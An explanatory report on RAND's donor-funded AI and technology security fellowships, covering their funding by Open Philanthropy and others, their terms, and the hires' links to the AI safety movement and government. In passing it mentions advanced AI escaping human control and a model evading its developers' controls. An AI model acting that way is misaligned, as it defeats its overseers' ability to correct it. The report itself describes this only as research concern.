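# RAND's technology and security policy fellowships and the movement of its staff into US government

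## How did RAND come to work on AI security?

RAND is an American nonprofit that does public policy research, much of it for the US government. Since 2023 it has used donations to pay for fellowships and fixed-term jobs on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. Some people in those posts went on to work in the White House, federal agencies, Congress and the government offices that test advanced AI models. The fellowships began in RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP), which Jeff Alstott, a former White House official, founded. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had also come from the White House. TASP has been part of the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) since October 2025.

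### What RAND is and who pays for it

RAND's name is a contraction of "research and development." The US Army Air Forces backed the original Project RAND in 1946, and RAND became an independent nonprofit two years later. Its researchers helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence during the Cold War and did foundational work in computing and AI. In 2023, ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future* reported a staff of nearly 2,000. RAND also runs a graduate school of public policy.

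Much of RAND's government work goes through four federally funded research and development centers. Such a center belongs to a private organization, but a federal department sponsors it and federal contracting rules govern it. RAND runs one for the Department of Homeland Security and three for the Department of War (Defense). The oldest, Project AIR FORCE, dates from 1946, and the Army's Arroyo Center dates from 1982. The centers produce studies and analysis, including on routine matters such as recruiting, supply and weapons purchasing.

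RAND's *How We're Funded* breaks down revenue for fiscal year 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025. The figures exclude subcontracts and research that RAND initiated itself.

| Source of revenue | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 334.2 | 71.2% |
| Contributions | 59.2 | 12.6% |
| Foundations | 32.2 | 6.9% |
| US state and local agencies | 13.8 | 2.9% |
| Non-US governments and international bodies | 11.8 | 2.5% |
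| Other nonprofits, universities, companies and the rest | 18.5 | 3.9% |

More than half of the federal money came from the military and other national security agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services and related agencies paid $72.6 million, so RAND does much more than defense contracting.

RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* gives a higher federal share, 92 percent, because it measures the share of US contracts and grants, excluding gifts. Contributions rose from $32.7 million in fiscal year 2024 to $96.7 million in fiscal year 2025. The 2025 figure is well above the $59.2 million in the table, which follows different rules. In the financial statements, an unconditional pledge counts as revenue when RAND receives the promise, even if the cash comes years later. At the end of fiscal year 2025, donors still owed RAND $51.3 million in pledges, about 68 percent of it from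 a single donor whom RAND does not name in the accounts.

Donations allowed RAND to build up a program on AI security without waiting for an agency to order one. A RAND contract sets out the research, its timetable and the date of the final report, so the client has a large say in what RAND studies. RAND says it seeks donations to work on problems that are "too big, too complex, or too new" for clients. Some donors choose the topic, while others make discretionary gifts and let RAND's president decide how to spend them. RAND says CAST starts much of its research on its own initiative, with donors' support.

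Officials often use RAND's work because they commissioned it. RAND can also do classified research, so it can work on problems that most think tanks never see, and it promises clients that it does not advocate specific policies. The Air Force has maintained its RAND center for about as long as the Air Force has existed, which is better evidence that officials believe RAND is neutral than the promise itself. RAND also has personal ties to government. Its *Leadership* page lists as trustees Chuck Hagel, a former secretary of defense, Janet Napolitano, a former secretary of homeland security, and Matthew Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser. None of this shows that any particular study of AI is sound, but an official who reads one may well have relied on RAND before.

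### Two officials leave the White House

RAND turned to AI security after Jason Matheny became its president. Matheny holds a doctorate in applied economics and a master's degree in public health, and earlier in his career he worked at the Center for Biosecurity, the World Bank and Oxford University. According to the *Jason Matheny Biography* on Congress's website, he then directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops new technology for the US intelligence agencies. After that he became founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018.

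Under President Biden, Matheny led White House policy on technology and national security. The job spanned the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and military policy for the president, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's science staff. He left for RAND in July 2022.

Alstott's career was similar to Matheny's. SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a biography for the Singapore Conference on AI, lists him as a program manager at IARPA, with a portfolio that included AI, biosecurity and forecasting. He then worked in the same two White House offices as Matheny. At the science office, he was an assistant director responsible for "technology competition and risks." His post on the National Security Council staff was director for technology and national security, the field Matheny led. He then founded TASP at RAND. The biography doesn't give a founding date,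 but RAND was paying for fellowships in the field from 2023.

So the first notable moves were out of government. Neither man's biography explains why he moved. Their earlier jobs suggest that they brought knowledge of which White House office handles which decision, and contacts who worked there. Young researchers who joined TASP had a director who had already held the kind of post they might want next. This does not prove that the director helped anyone get such a post, and the later moves into government need their own evidence.

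### From TASP to CAST

RAND placed TASP in Global and Emerging Risks, one of its seven research divisions. The division contains none of RAND's four federally funded centers. RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) lists its subjects as AI, biotechnology, climate change and strategic competition between states. It also has a China center and a center on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Jim Mitre ran the division until January 2026, when he became chief research officer (RAND, 2026). Matan Chorev took over in March. Like Mitre, Chorev had worked in government. He was principal deputy director of the secretary of state's policy planning staff before he joined RAND in 2025.

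TASP and the Meselson Center were the division's first two centers. TASP studied how "dual-use" technologies, which have both beneficial and dangerous applications, change competition and threats between countries. Its main examples were AI and biotechnology. The Meselson Center worked on reducing the risks from biological threats and emerging technologies. The two centers' fields had come to overlap, since software that helps a scientist design a medicine may also help someone design a pathogen. RAND merged the centers into CAST on October 1, 2025, with the stated purpose of bringing policy analysis and technical expertise together.

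RAND's newsletter announcing the merger gives a fair idea of the work at that point. With the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, RAND researchers had assessed more than 1,100 publicly available AI tools for biology. They chose 57 at the frontier for detailed study and put 13 in the highest category of concern. Many of the riskiest were open source, so an attacker could get them as easily as a laboratory could. Another team, studying the electricity supply for data centers, found 66 barriers to expanding the power grid and estimated that its remedies could free 92 to 297 gigawatts by 2030. In a third piece, Mitre and three colleagues described six ways AI might lead to war and judged each unlikely to start a major war directly. The power grid study might surprise someone who knew the center only through its ties to people worried about AI catastrophe.

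CAST has since set out eight research areas. One is compute, the processing power needed to build and run advanced AI. RAND researchers also study compute as a policy tool, because a government that can count or restrict chips has some control over who trains the largest models. Another area is the security of AI systems themselves. Much of the concern is about theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, because a thief who copies them has in effect copied the model. CAST also runs a project called Canary with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to test whether frontier models could help someone make dangerous biological agents.

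In RAND's July 23, 2026, interview *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*, CAST director Sella Nevo called the center "pivotal in recent years to U.S. policy." He argued that few organizations combine technical knowledge of AI with standing among national security officials. RAND fits that description, but Nevo's claim about CAST's influence is an assessment of his own center and has to be checked against actual decisions, such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI (Executive Order 14110).

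Nevo came to the job from the biological side of the merger. He led a team at Google that used machine learning to forecast floods. According to edX's *Sella Nevo*, he later directed the Meselson Center. RAND's advertisement for a head of AI security research, reproduced on the job site Teal, called Nevo rather than Alstott the founding director of CAST. Alstott had founded the larger program's AI policy arm.

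By December 2026, RAND's *Staff* page listed Steph Guerra, not Nevo, as director of CAST. The page is undated, but RAND still presented Nevo as director on July 23, so the change probably came between then and early December. RAND gives no reason for it in either place. Guerra is a biologist who, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Stephanie Guerra*, worked at the Department of Veterans Affairs and the White House science office before RAND, on subjects including biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Her appointment again gave the center a director from the White House science office, where Matheny and Alstott had also served.

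### The AI safety community and its funders

RAND filled some of its AI posts from the AI safety community, the researchers, funders and organizations chiefly concerned with severe risks from advanced AI. These risks include AI that helps people build biological weapons and AI that escapes human control. The community includes the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on these risks. People also move from RAND to the center. The center's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* lists Aaron Frank, a former RAND researcher, as director of research at the center's new Frontier Security Institute.

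Governments have set up offices to test advanced AI models, and these have drawn on the same pool of specialists. The American office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has worked there under two administrations, as the OpenAI Foundation noted when he joined its board. Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute.

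The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a separate nonprofit, places people with technical knowledge as fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND. Different organizations chose the Horizon fellows at RAND and the fellows on RAND's own stipend, so a count of RAND's alumni in government has to separate the two groups, even though they may have worked in the same office.

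A good deal of the money comes from the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. Many of them concluded that they should devote a large share of their donations and careers to reducing the dangers of advanced AI, and the movement became an important source of funds and recruits for AI safety work. Not everyone who works on AI safety is an effective altruist, though, and a job at CAST does not indicate that someone is an effective altruist or works on AI safety.

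The most important funder for RAND's fellowships is Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook. Its gifts to RAND totaled millions of dollars. RAND's list of unrestricted gifts for fiscal year 2025 includes one from the National Philanthropic Trust "as recommended by Coefficient Giving." The list of directed gifts includes Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to AI safety work. RAND includes donors on that list if they gave at least $100,000, but does not publish individual amounts.

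## Who paid for RAND's AI fellowships, and on what terms?

The clearest record of who paid for the fellowships comes from Open Philanthropy. In April 2023, nine months after Matheny left the White House, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. He used it to start a "technology policy training program" and a research fund. Most of the gifts that followed also went partly to the training program.

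The training program is almost certainly the fellowships under another name. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, keeps its own public record of gifts that Open Philanthropy recommends. It lists an April 2024 gift with the same two purposes as *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, with "Fellowships" in the title where the description has "training program."

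### The gifts for AI work

| Award date | Amount | Training program | Other stated uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Named | Research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Named | Graduate school, China research center, research fund |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Named | Research fund |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Probably included | "Multiple initiatives" |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Not named | TASP as a whole |
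| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Named | Graduate school, China research center, research fund |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Not named | Canary, the AI testing project with METR |

The first six gifts add up to $32 million, and the Canary gift brings the total to $42 million. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes the largest gift for general use, which also paid for RAND's graduate school and a new center for China studies. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists the same four uses for the much smaller gift of May 2025. The Canary gift appears in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, a copy of the funder's grant record.

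The July 2024 gift appears to have been $5 million and probably paid for the training program. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*, which covers the August gift, mentions support from July but gives no amount. Open Philanthropy lists three gifts to RAND for AI work in 2024, and the one that isn't the April or August gift is for $5 million. It has the same title as the gifts of October 2023 and May 2025, both of which paid for the training program.

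The fellowships' share of this money is not public. Four gifts, worth $21 million in total, were explicitly for the training program, but each also paid for something else. The gifts most closely tied to the fellowships, from April 2023 and April 2024, total $8 million, which Matheny split between the training program and the research fund in unknown proportions. The $6 million for TASP may have paid some fellows, since TASP ran the fellowship, or it may all have gone to salaried researchers and other costs. At most, $32 million from the first six gifts went to fellowships, and the true figure is almost certainly well below that.

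### What a discretionary gift allowed

When Good Ventures helped pay for a RAND study of marijuana legalization in Vermont, it knew what it was buying. In 2014 the state's governor signed a law that required the study and set its deadline and some of its topics, but provided no money for it. A RAND researcher estimated that a useful study would cost at least $123,000. The state contributed $20,000 and Good Ventures paid the other $103,000. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* describes the funder's doubts at length, including that RAND's rates were "fairly high" and that Vermont might never legalize the drug.

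The AI gifts came with no such assignment. Under the rules of the USC Schaeffer Institute, a policy research institute at the University of Southern California, gifts "by definition, do not include restrictions on research or publication," while for other funding its researchers protect their right to publish by contract. These are not RAND's rules, but they describe the usual difference between gifts and other funding.

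A research contract is poorly suited to paying a fellow who hasn't yet chosen a project. With a gift, RAND could recruit promising people first and settle their topics later. It could also move them to a new problem without asking a client to amend a contract.

Matheny probably had less discretion than it sounds. Open Philanthropy's public description of each gift includes his plan for the money, so the funder knew the plan by the time it published the description and may well have known it before giving. Open Philanthropy also made six gifts in 25 months instead of one large one. It could look at what RAND had done before giving again, so Matheny, as RAND's president, had a reason to keep the funder satisfied. Open Philanthropy had less influence than a client has under a contract, since RAND did not owe it a specific report. Its influence would be strongest over the programs that had no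 other source of money.

### What the funder wanted

Open Philanthropy explained its reasons briefly. It wrote in 2023 that Matheny's past work on technology and security had impressed it and that RAND was "well-positioned to use such funding to great impact." The research fund was meant to give policymakers the information they need for "wise decisions" about emerging technology and security. Open Philanthropy repeated these reasons almost word for word in April 2024. The public explanation of the $103,000 marijuana report is many times longer than that of the $10.5 million gift.

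The funder classed all of these gifts under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence," even though some of the money went to China studies and a graduate school. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI governance grantmaking, recommended most of them. Trevor Levin, of the AI governance and policy team, recommended the gifts for TASP and Canary.

Open Philanthropy had also backed Matheny before. It had provided nearly all the money for CSET, the technology policy center he built from nothing at Georgetown. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) puts the amount at $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy had seen his work there, which helps explain why it was willing to leave the spending decisions at RAND to him.

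Open Philanthropy said its AI gifts were for training and better information for policymakers, and did not mention placing fellows in government. It came a little closer with a separate biosecurity gift, also at Matheny's discretion, saying that part of the money would help "build the talent pipeline for biosecurity." A training program in technology policy would naturally produce people who want policy jobs, many of which are in government, and Open Philanthropy probably foresaw this. Any claim that it intended more than its stated aims would need other evidence.

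### Why the published totals differ

Sources give two different totals for Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND in 2023. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny in September 2024 that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk. His letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) cites the April and October gifts in a footnote. Those gifts were $5.5 million and $10.5 million, so Cruz's total is correct.

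Politico had earlier reported "more than $15 million," and DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* gave $15.5 million. That figure fits the April gift plus $10 million for biosecurity, not the sum of the two AI gifts. The $15.5 million and the AI total therefore both include the April gift, so adding them counts it twice.

Open Philanthropy lists its biosecurity gift as $14 million, without a date. It may have given $10 million in 2023 and added $4 million later, but that is a guess, with some support from tax filings. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a summary of those filings, reports that Good Ventures gave RAND $39.3 million in 2023 and 2024. The five AI gifts from those years total $29.5 million. Adding $10 million for biosecurity brings the total to $39.5 million, close to the reported amount, while adding $14 million brings it to $43.5 million. The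 match could be a coincidence, because a foundation may pay a gift in a later year than it awards it. Some of Open Philanthropy's money also reached RAND through the National Philanthropic Trust, a separate charity, and would not appear as a Good Ventures grant.

### How much the gifts mattered to RAND

The gifts were small relative to RAND's total income. They came to $32 million over the 25 months from the first gift to the sixth, or about $15 million a year. That is about 3 percent of RAND's fiscal year 2025 revenue of $469.7 million. RAND could continue most of its work without the gifts.

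The fellowships, though, depended on donations far more than RAND as a whole did, and Open Philanthropy gave a very large share of RAND's donations. Four of its AI gifts, worth $24 million in total, fell in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. If RAND recorded all four as contributions that year, they made up nearly three-quarters of its $32.7 million in contributions. This is a rough estimate because the accounts do not break contributions down by donor, but it is a better guide to the fellowships' position than the 3 percent figure.

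Open Philanthropy's two known AI gifts in fiscal year 2025, including Canary, came to $12.5 million. That was about 13 percent of RAND's contributions that year, which were much larger than the year before. RAND seems to have become less dependent on one funder for its donations, although an unnamed donor accounts for most of its unpaid pledges.

In November 2024 RAND (2024) announced that a fundraising campaign begun in March 2020 had raised $466 million, the most in its history. During the campaign RAND set up the Global and Emerging Risks division, where TASP sat, along with 18 new centers, institutes and endowed posts. The announcement's list of notable contributors includes the Gates Foundation, Arnold Ventures and the Lowy Family Foundation, but oddly omits Open Philanthropy, which was paying for much of the new work on AI and had by then given $29.5 million for AI work alone. Open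 Philanthropy had published the gifts, and RAND now names it, as Coefficient Giving, among its donors, so RAND was not hiding the relationship.

### The other donors

RAND lists about 20 philanthropic supporters of its Global and Emerging Risks division. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures appear separately, although they have the same main donors. Several others have ties to effective altruism, including Founders Pledge, Longview and Effektiv Spenden, a German organization that passes donations on to charities. The list also includes donors outside that movement, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts.

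Jaan Tallinn's support is the easiest to connect to the fellowships. According to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*, Tallinn gave TASP $1 million in 2025, plus $22,000 in matching money, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. General support can pay for almost anything a center does, including fellows. Founders Pledge gave RAND $1 million in 2024, according to Grantable, but the summary doesn't state what the grant was for.

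The largest sum from another source went to Canary, a collaboration between METR and RAND to test AI models. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary from the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large projects. About $17 million was for METR, leaving roughly $21 million for the rest of the collaboration. Open Philanthropy's $10 million for Canary came a year later and may be part of the same $38 million, so adding the two could count it twice.

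Open Philanthropy also indirectly supports some fellows at RAND through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places some of its own fellows there. Cruz pointed out Open Philanthropy's support for Horizon in the Senate Commerce Committee letter. The table of gifts does not include any of this money.

### RAND's rules on donors

RAND's rules mostly concern what researchers disclose and whether they stand to gain personally. *Research Integrity* commits RAND to training staff about conflicts of interest, screening projects, requiring disclosure and naming the source of funding for published research. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, last revised in 2022, asks research teams to report their sources of support as fully as feasible, avoid conflicts and stay independent. The standards do not limit how much a single donor may give.

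RAND also tells readers that donors do not dictate its conclusions. *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation*, a RAND study of the demand for AI capability, includes a notice that its findings "do not necessarily reflect the policy preferences or interests" of donors. Readers cannot tell from the report alone whether RAND follows this policy.

RAND staff in every field must take conflict training and report their interests, but stricter and much more detailed procedures apply only to research funded by federal health agencies. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research*, in force since July 2026, requires researchers to report their own financial interests and those of their household, including shares worth more than $5,000 in a company related to their work. RAND checks the disclosures every quarter, and its lawyers can require a researcher to sell shares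 or leave part of a project.

Such rules would cover an AI researcher who owned shares in a chip company. They are less useful against the pressure that a large gift to RAND can create, because the researcher may have no personal stake in the gift. For that pressure, RAND relies on its review of research and on telling readers who paid.

A fellow who briefs an official, or later takes a job in the official's agency, does so without the funding notice that a published study can include. Cruz sought this information in the Senate Commerce Committee letter by asking RAND to identify everyone whose work there another organization had paid for since January 2021. RAND's public donor lists don't show this, because they match donors to RAND or to a division, never to an individual fellow.

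## How do the fellowships work, and whom did RAND hire?

RAND offered two main kinds of temporary post in its AI program. Fellows receive a stipend and spend most of their time on independent research. Fixed-term staff are RAND employees who join a team and earn a salary. For these posts, RAND hired people from AI safety organizations, as well as a former diplomat, a specialist in cyberattacks and several people still at university.

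### The terms of the fellowship

RAND accepts fellowship applications from people at every stage from undergraduate to mid-career. *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, a 2025 notice on the effective altruism movement's website, describes the aim as developing new "policy analysts and implementors." People who implement national policy mostly work in government, so RAND seems to have had government careers in mind. Open Philanthropy never quite said this in its published reasons for its gifts.

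In that notice, a fellowship normally lasted one year and could be extended for two more. A later Effective Altruism notice shortened the usual term to six months, with renewals up to three years. Fellows could work full-time or part-time, from home or from an office in the United States or Britain. Effective Altruism's *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, posted after the 2025 merger, kept these terms and added a preference for San Francisco or Washington. Both later notices carry a warning that AI generated their text, so a small detail may be wrong, but all their main terms match.

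American fellows receive between $40,000 and $200,000, plus help with health and dental insurance. British fellows' pay depends on their experience. RAND doesn't explain in the notices how it picks a figure or whether the range is for a full year, though it probably is. RAND could offer the lower end to a student and the upper end to someone leaving a senior job. By comparison, RAND's *Stanton Fellows* describes a year-long fellowship in nuclear security that pays $75,000 to doctoral students and $110,000 to postdoctoral researchers.

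Fellows in both the AI and nuclear programs spend most of the week on independent research and up to one day on projects commissioned by RAND's clients. In the AI program, a RAND policy expert mentors each fellow, whose research must fall within the center's fields.

Fellows in those fields can work on very different projects. Gabriel Kulp, who was working toward a doctorate in AI, studied how to protect the most sensitive AI data centers from the most capable attackers. According to MATS's *Gabriel Kulp*, he was also starting to build and test prototypes of secure computing equipment. He had earlier worked on hardware features that could help governments control the use of exported AI chips. Sihao Huang, a doctoral candidate at Oxford, worked on semiconductor policy as a fellow, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast.

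The stipend also lets fellows start with a research question instead of having to find funding first, which takes up much of a normal RAND career. RAND tells prospective employees that its researchers propose projects and secure the funding for them. This would be hard for a newcomer with no clients, especially in a field where agencies had not yet worked out what they wanted to know.

### What clearance and client work add

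Fellows must be able to obtain and keep a security clearance, which is a government's decision that it can trust a person with classified information. In the United States, an agency or contractor has to sponsor the applicant, and investigators then look into matters such as the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. This often takes months.

An existing clearance can remove much of that wait for someone who later applies to a federal agency. Agencies generally accept one another's investigations if they are recent and thorough enough for the new job. A manager who needs an AI specialist this month may well prefer an applicant who can read classified files on the first day. The advantage is greatest in defense and intelligence, and much smaller in jobs that involve no classified work.

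RAND required fellows to be able to get a security clearance, but not every fellow necessarily got one. A contractor can normally sponsor someone for a clearance only if their work requires access to classified information, and writing a public paper about chip exports does not. Fellows would most likely need access for client projects. RAND tells applicants to its summer program that many positions on national security or defense projects require a clearance or eligibility for one. The one day a week that fellows spend on client work may therefore matter more to their later careers than the amount of time suggests.

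A fellow who is eligible for an American clearance but does not hold one still meets the basic conditions, such as citizenship, for many federal security jobs. British residents could qualify for the fellowship through British clearance rules, but this would not help them get a job in an American agency.

Client work also teaches fellows how officials use research. An agency may need a short answer before a meeting and have little use for a long paper a year later. Fellows may also meet the officials who commissioned a project, who can then judge the fellows' work. But one day a week comes to only about 26 days over a six-month fellowship, and the notices describe client work as an opportunity, so some fellows may have done none.

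### The salaried posts

In 2025 RAND advertised for "AI policy research residents" and "technical AI policy research scientists" at TASP. These were one-year jobs, renewable for up to three years in total, with a chance of longer employment afterward. RAND offered the scientists between $115,400 and $246,600, depending on seniority, and the residents the same range.

RAND asked more of these applicants than of fellows, requiring a doctorate, a master's degree with three years of relevant experience, or a bachelor's degree with five. Applicants for the scientists' post had to submit a writing sample and propose a research project, explaining which policy decisions it might inform and what they were still unsure about. RAND's *Technical AI Policy Associate* advertised a more junior post, with pay starting at $47,100.

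In 2026 RAND changed the terms. RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) and *AI Policy Research Resident, Associate / Specialist* both offered an initial three-year term that could be renewed.

| | Fellowship | Salaried post, 2025 | Salaried post, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual length | Six months, renewable up to three years | One year, renewable up to three | Three years, renewable |
| US pay | $40,000 to $200,000 | $115,400 to $246,600 | $110,900 to $183,300 |
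| Minimum education | None stated | Degree, plus experience for those without a doctorate | Same as 2025 |
| Ability to get a clearance | Required | Preferred | Preferred |
| Client work | Up to one day a week | No stated limit | No stated limit |

The maximum pay for the middle of the three grades fell from $209,000 to $183,300, or about 12 percent. The overall advertised maximum fell further because the 2026 advertisements left out the most senior grade. Between those advertisements, the bottom of the range had dropped to $88,000, while the top varied. RAND advertised the scientists' post at up to $145,200 in late 2025, and *AI Policy Research Resident*, from January 2026, offered up to $211,900. RAND gave no reason for the changes.

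RAND was stricter about clearance for fellows, who might still be undergraduates, than for salaried experts. One likely explanation is that many people with strong technical knowledge of AI are not American citizens. Requiring all salaried researchers to be eligible for clearance would have ruled out most of these people. RAND could instead hire them for unclassified work, and much of CAST's research is public.

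The preference also affects who can later move into government. A noncitizen on RAND's staff could write an influential paper on chip exports but would have little chance of a federal security job. Some RAND posts required applicants to be able to get a clearance, including one in Washington that also asked for a doctorate and at least three years' experience.

Salaried staff probably had more contact with officials than fellows did. RAND's advertisement for residents promised "extensive government and industry connections," and one of the hiring teams did rapid-response work for decision-makers, recently including a response to the White House's request for comments on its AI Action Plan. RAND wanted residents who could develop policy options when a "policy window" opened, a short period when officials are ready to act, which is close to what a policy adviser inside an agency does.

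### Why RAND made the posts temporary

RAND said in 2025 that one-year appointments would "create the urgency needed to drive ambitious change." It may have meant this, since AI changes quickly and a researcher with twelve months has reason to publish soon. But in 2026 RAND advertised three-year appointments without mentioning urgency, so either it had changed its mind or urgency had not been the main reason.

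Money is a more convincing explanation for the longer terms. RAND paid for much of this work with gifts, and in 2023 it did not know how many more would come. Unlike a permanent job, a one-year appointment can end when a gift runs out. By 2025 RAND had received several more gifts, and tens of millions of dollars in pledges from all its donors combined, so it could more easily commit to three-year terms. RAND has not confirmed that this was the reason.

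Few people in 2023 had a long record in AI policy, so RAND could not rely on track records when hiring. Unlike a permanent post, a six-month fellowship let RAND take on a promising physics graduate or computer scientist and see their work before deciding whether to renew. It was also open to people who were not free to take a normal job, such as doctoral students.

The salaried posts better suited people who already had experience. RAND said it would like candidates who had worked in the White House, Congress or a federal agency, and it also valued experience at leading AI companies. Such people are expensive to hire and may not want to stay at a think tank for good. With a short appointment, they could contribute and still return to government or industry.

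Because the fellowships are temporary, fellows regularly need new jobs. Permanent researchers might leave for the same jobs, but a fellow on a six-month term has to start thinking about the next one almost immediately. RAND used its alumni's later jobs to attract applicants, telling them in its 2025 advertisements that TASP alumni had gone on to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and Congress, as well as Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It was presenting government as one of several good next steps.

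### Where RAND looked for recruits

The effective altruism movement's job board listed RAND's fellowship, as well as salaried posts at RAND. One listing, *AI Evaluations Research Associate*, advertised a job on the TASP team that tested AI capabilities, with a deadline in July 2025. In June 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed one of the new three-year posts.

The board presented the fellowship as a way to build "career capital," a term effective altruists use for the skills, contacts and credentials that help someone do more good later. A reader who accepted this description would see RAND as a step toward something else, but RAND may not have described the fellowship that way.

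RAND's fellowship also appeared on the job board of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and has close ties to effective altruism. Its *RAND Corporation* page describes research on governing "broadly capable" AI and on AI in synthetic biology, and links to 80,000 Hours' case for trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. A reader who wanted to act on that case could go straight to a list of openings at RAND.

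A listing alone is weak evidence of what RAND intended, because the people who run a job board can add a vacancy without the employer's help. RAND's own hiring plans are stronger evidence. In August 2026 the Effective Altruism board listed a job for a CAST recruiter, whose duties included building "talent pipelines across AI and national security communities." So by then CAST wanted a regular supply of candidates from both fields and was willing to hire someone to find them.

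RAND advertised its *AI Policy Research Resident* post on ClearanceJobs, a job board for people with security clearances, using almost the same text as the notice on a general AI job board. Other CAST vacancies appeared on a Massachusetts site for AI jobs. A former intelligence analyst with no interest in effective altruism could have found these posts on job sites and applied.

RAND's requirements accommodated people from the AI safety community without limiting the jobs to them. In 2025 applicants could show their interest in the subject through personal blog posts as well as degrees or publications. This helped people who had learned about AI risk online, where the AI safety community holds many of its debates. One of the two 2026 advertisements required familiarity with the "catastrophic risks" of AI. It also asked for the ability to weigh safety against innovation, competitiveness and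 feasibility, which someone who cared only about catastrophe might lack. The other, published in April, did not mention catastrophic risk.

Training programs were another route to RAND. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank focused on the risks of advanced AI, runs a fellowship for people who want careers in AI policy. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* lists RAND among the places where its alumni have found full-time work.

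### People from AI safety organizations

Ashwin Acharya is the clearest example of RAND recruiting from the AI safety community. According to The Org's *Ashwin Acharya*, Acharya was a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's long-term survival. Before joining RAND as a fellow, Acharya also worked at IAPS and at Rethink Priorities, a research organization with roots in effective altruism.

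Acharya also had more conventional credentials, including a physics degree from the University of Chicago and a master's in security studies from Georgetown. Acharya had worked at CSET, the Georgetown center that Matheny founded. This may have helped Acharya get noticed at RAND, but The Org lists no dates, so it is unclear whether Acharya and Matheny overlapped at CSET. Acharya would have been a plausible candidate for a security policy fellowship even without the jobs in AI safety.

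Anjay Friedman, who has a bachelor's degree in computer science, came to RAND from the technical side of the AI safety community. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, lists his earlier work at Redwood Research and Constellation on its page *Anjay Friedman*. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, and Constellation is a Berkeley center where many AI safety researchers work. At RAND he worked on AI security and emergency response, and then on how countries could verify that others were keeping an AI agreement. MATS calls him a researcher at RAND, so he may have held a salaried post rather than a fellowship.

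RAND had a practical reason to hire people like Friedman, because Redwood was one of the few places to find staff who understood how an advanced model might evade its developers' controls. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) describes the federal government's own AI teams as "typically small, overextended" and short of the range of skills a major AI crisis would need. Most American specialists in AI security work outside the federal government, and the institute names both RAND and Redwood among the organizations that have such expertise.

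The program's leaders also had ties to effective altruism. In December 2023, VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* reported that the five people who wrote a RAND study on protecting model weights, including Matheny, Alstott and Nevo, were all "strongly connected" to the movement. As evidence, the article quoted an enthusiastic profile of Nevo on an effective altruism website and Politico's description of Matheny and Alstott as "well-known effective altruists." It offered no specific evidence about the other two authors.

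Nevo told VentureBeat that these connections were unsurprising. Until recently, he said, effective altruists had been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably dealt with them. Nevo was defending his own center, but his argument is reasonable. If RAND had chosen people only for their experience in AI safety, whatever their philosophy, it would still have hired a good number of effective altruists in 2023.

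His argument is weaker for later hires, because far more people were working on AI security by 2026. It also doesn't rule out that leaders with ties to the movement found it easier to recruit people they knew. Showing that RAND favored effective altruists would require comparing the people it hired with those it rejected, but RAND does not publish a list of its applicants.

### People from government and other fields

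Matt Chessen had been a career diplomat and deputy science and technology adviser to the secretary of state, and had led the State Department's AI strategy. According to Lawfare's *Matt Chessen*, Chessen then became a RAND fellow and led work on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence. So the title of fellow covered both people at the start of their careers and people senior enough to run a line of research.

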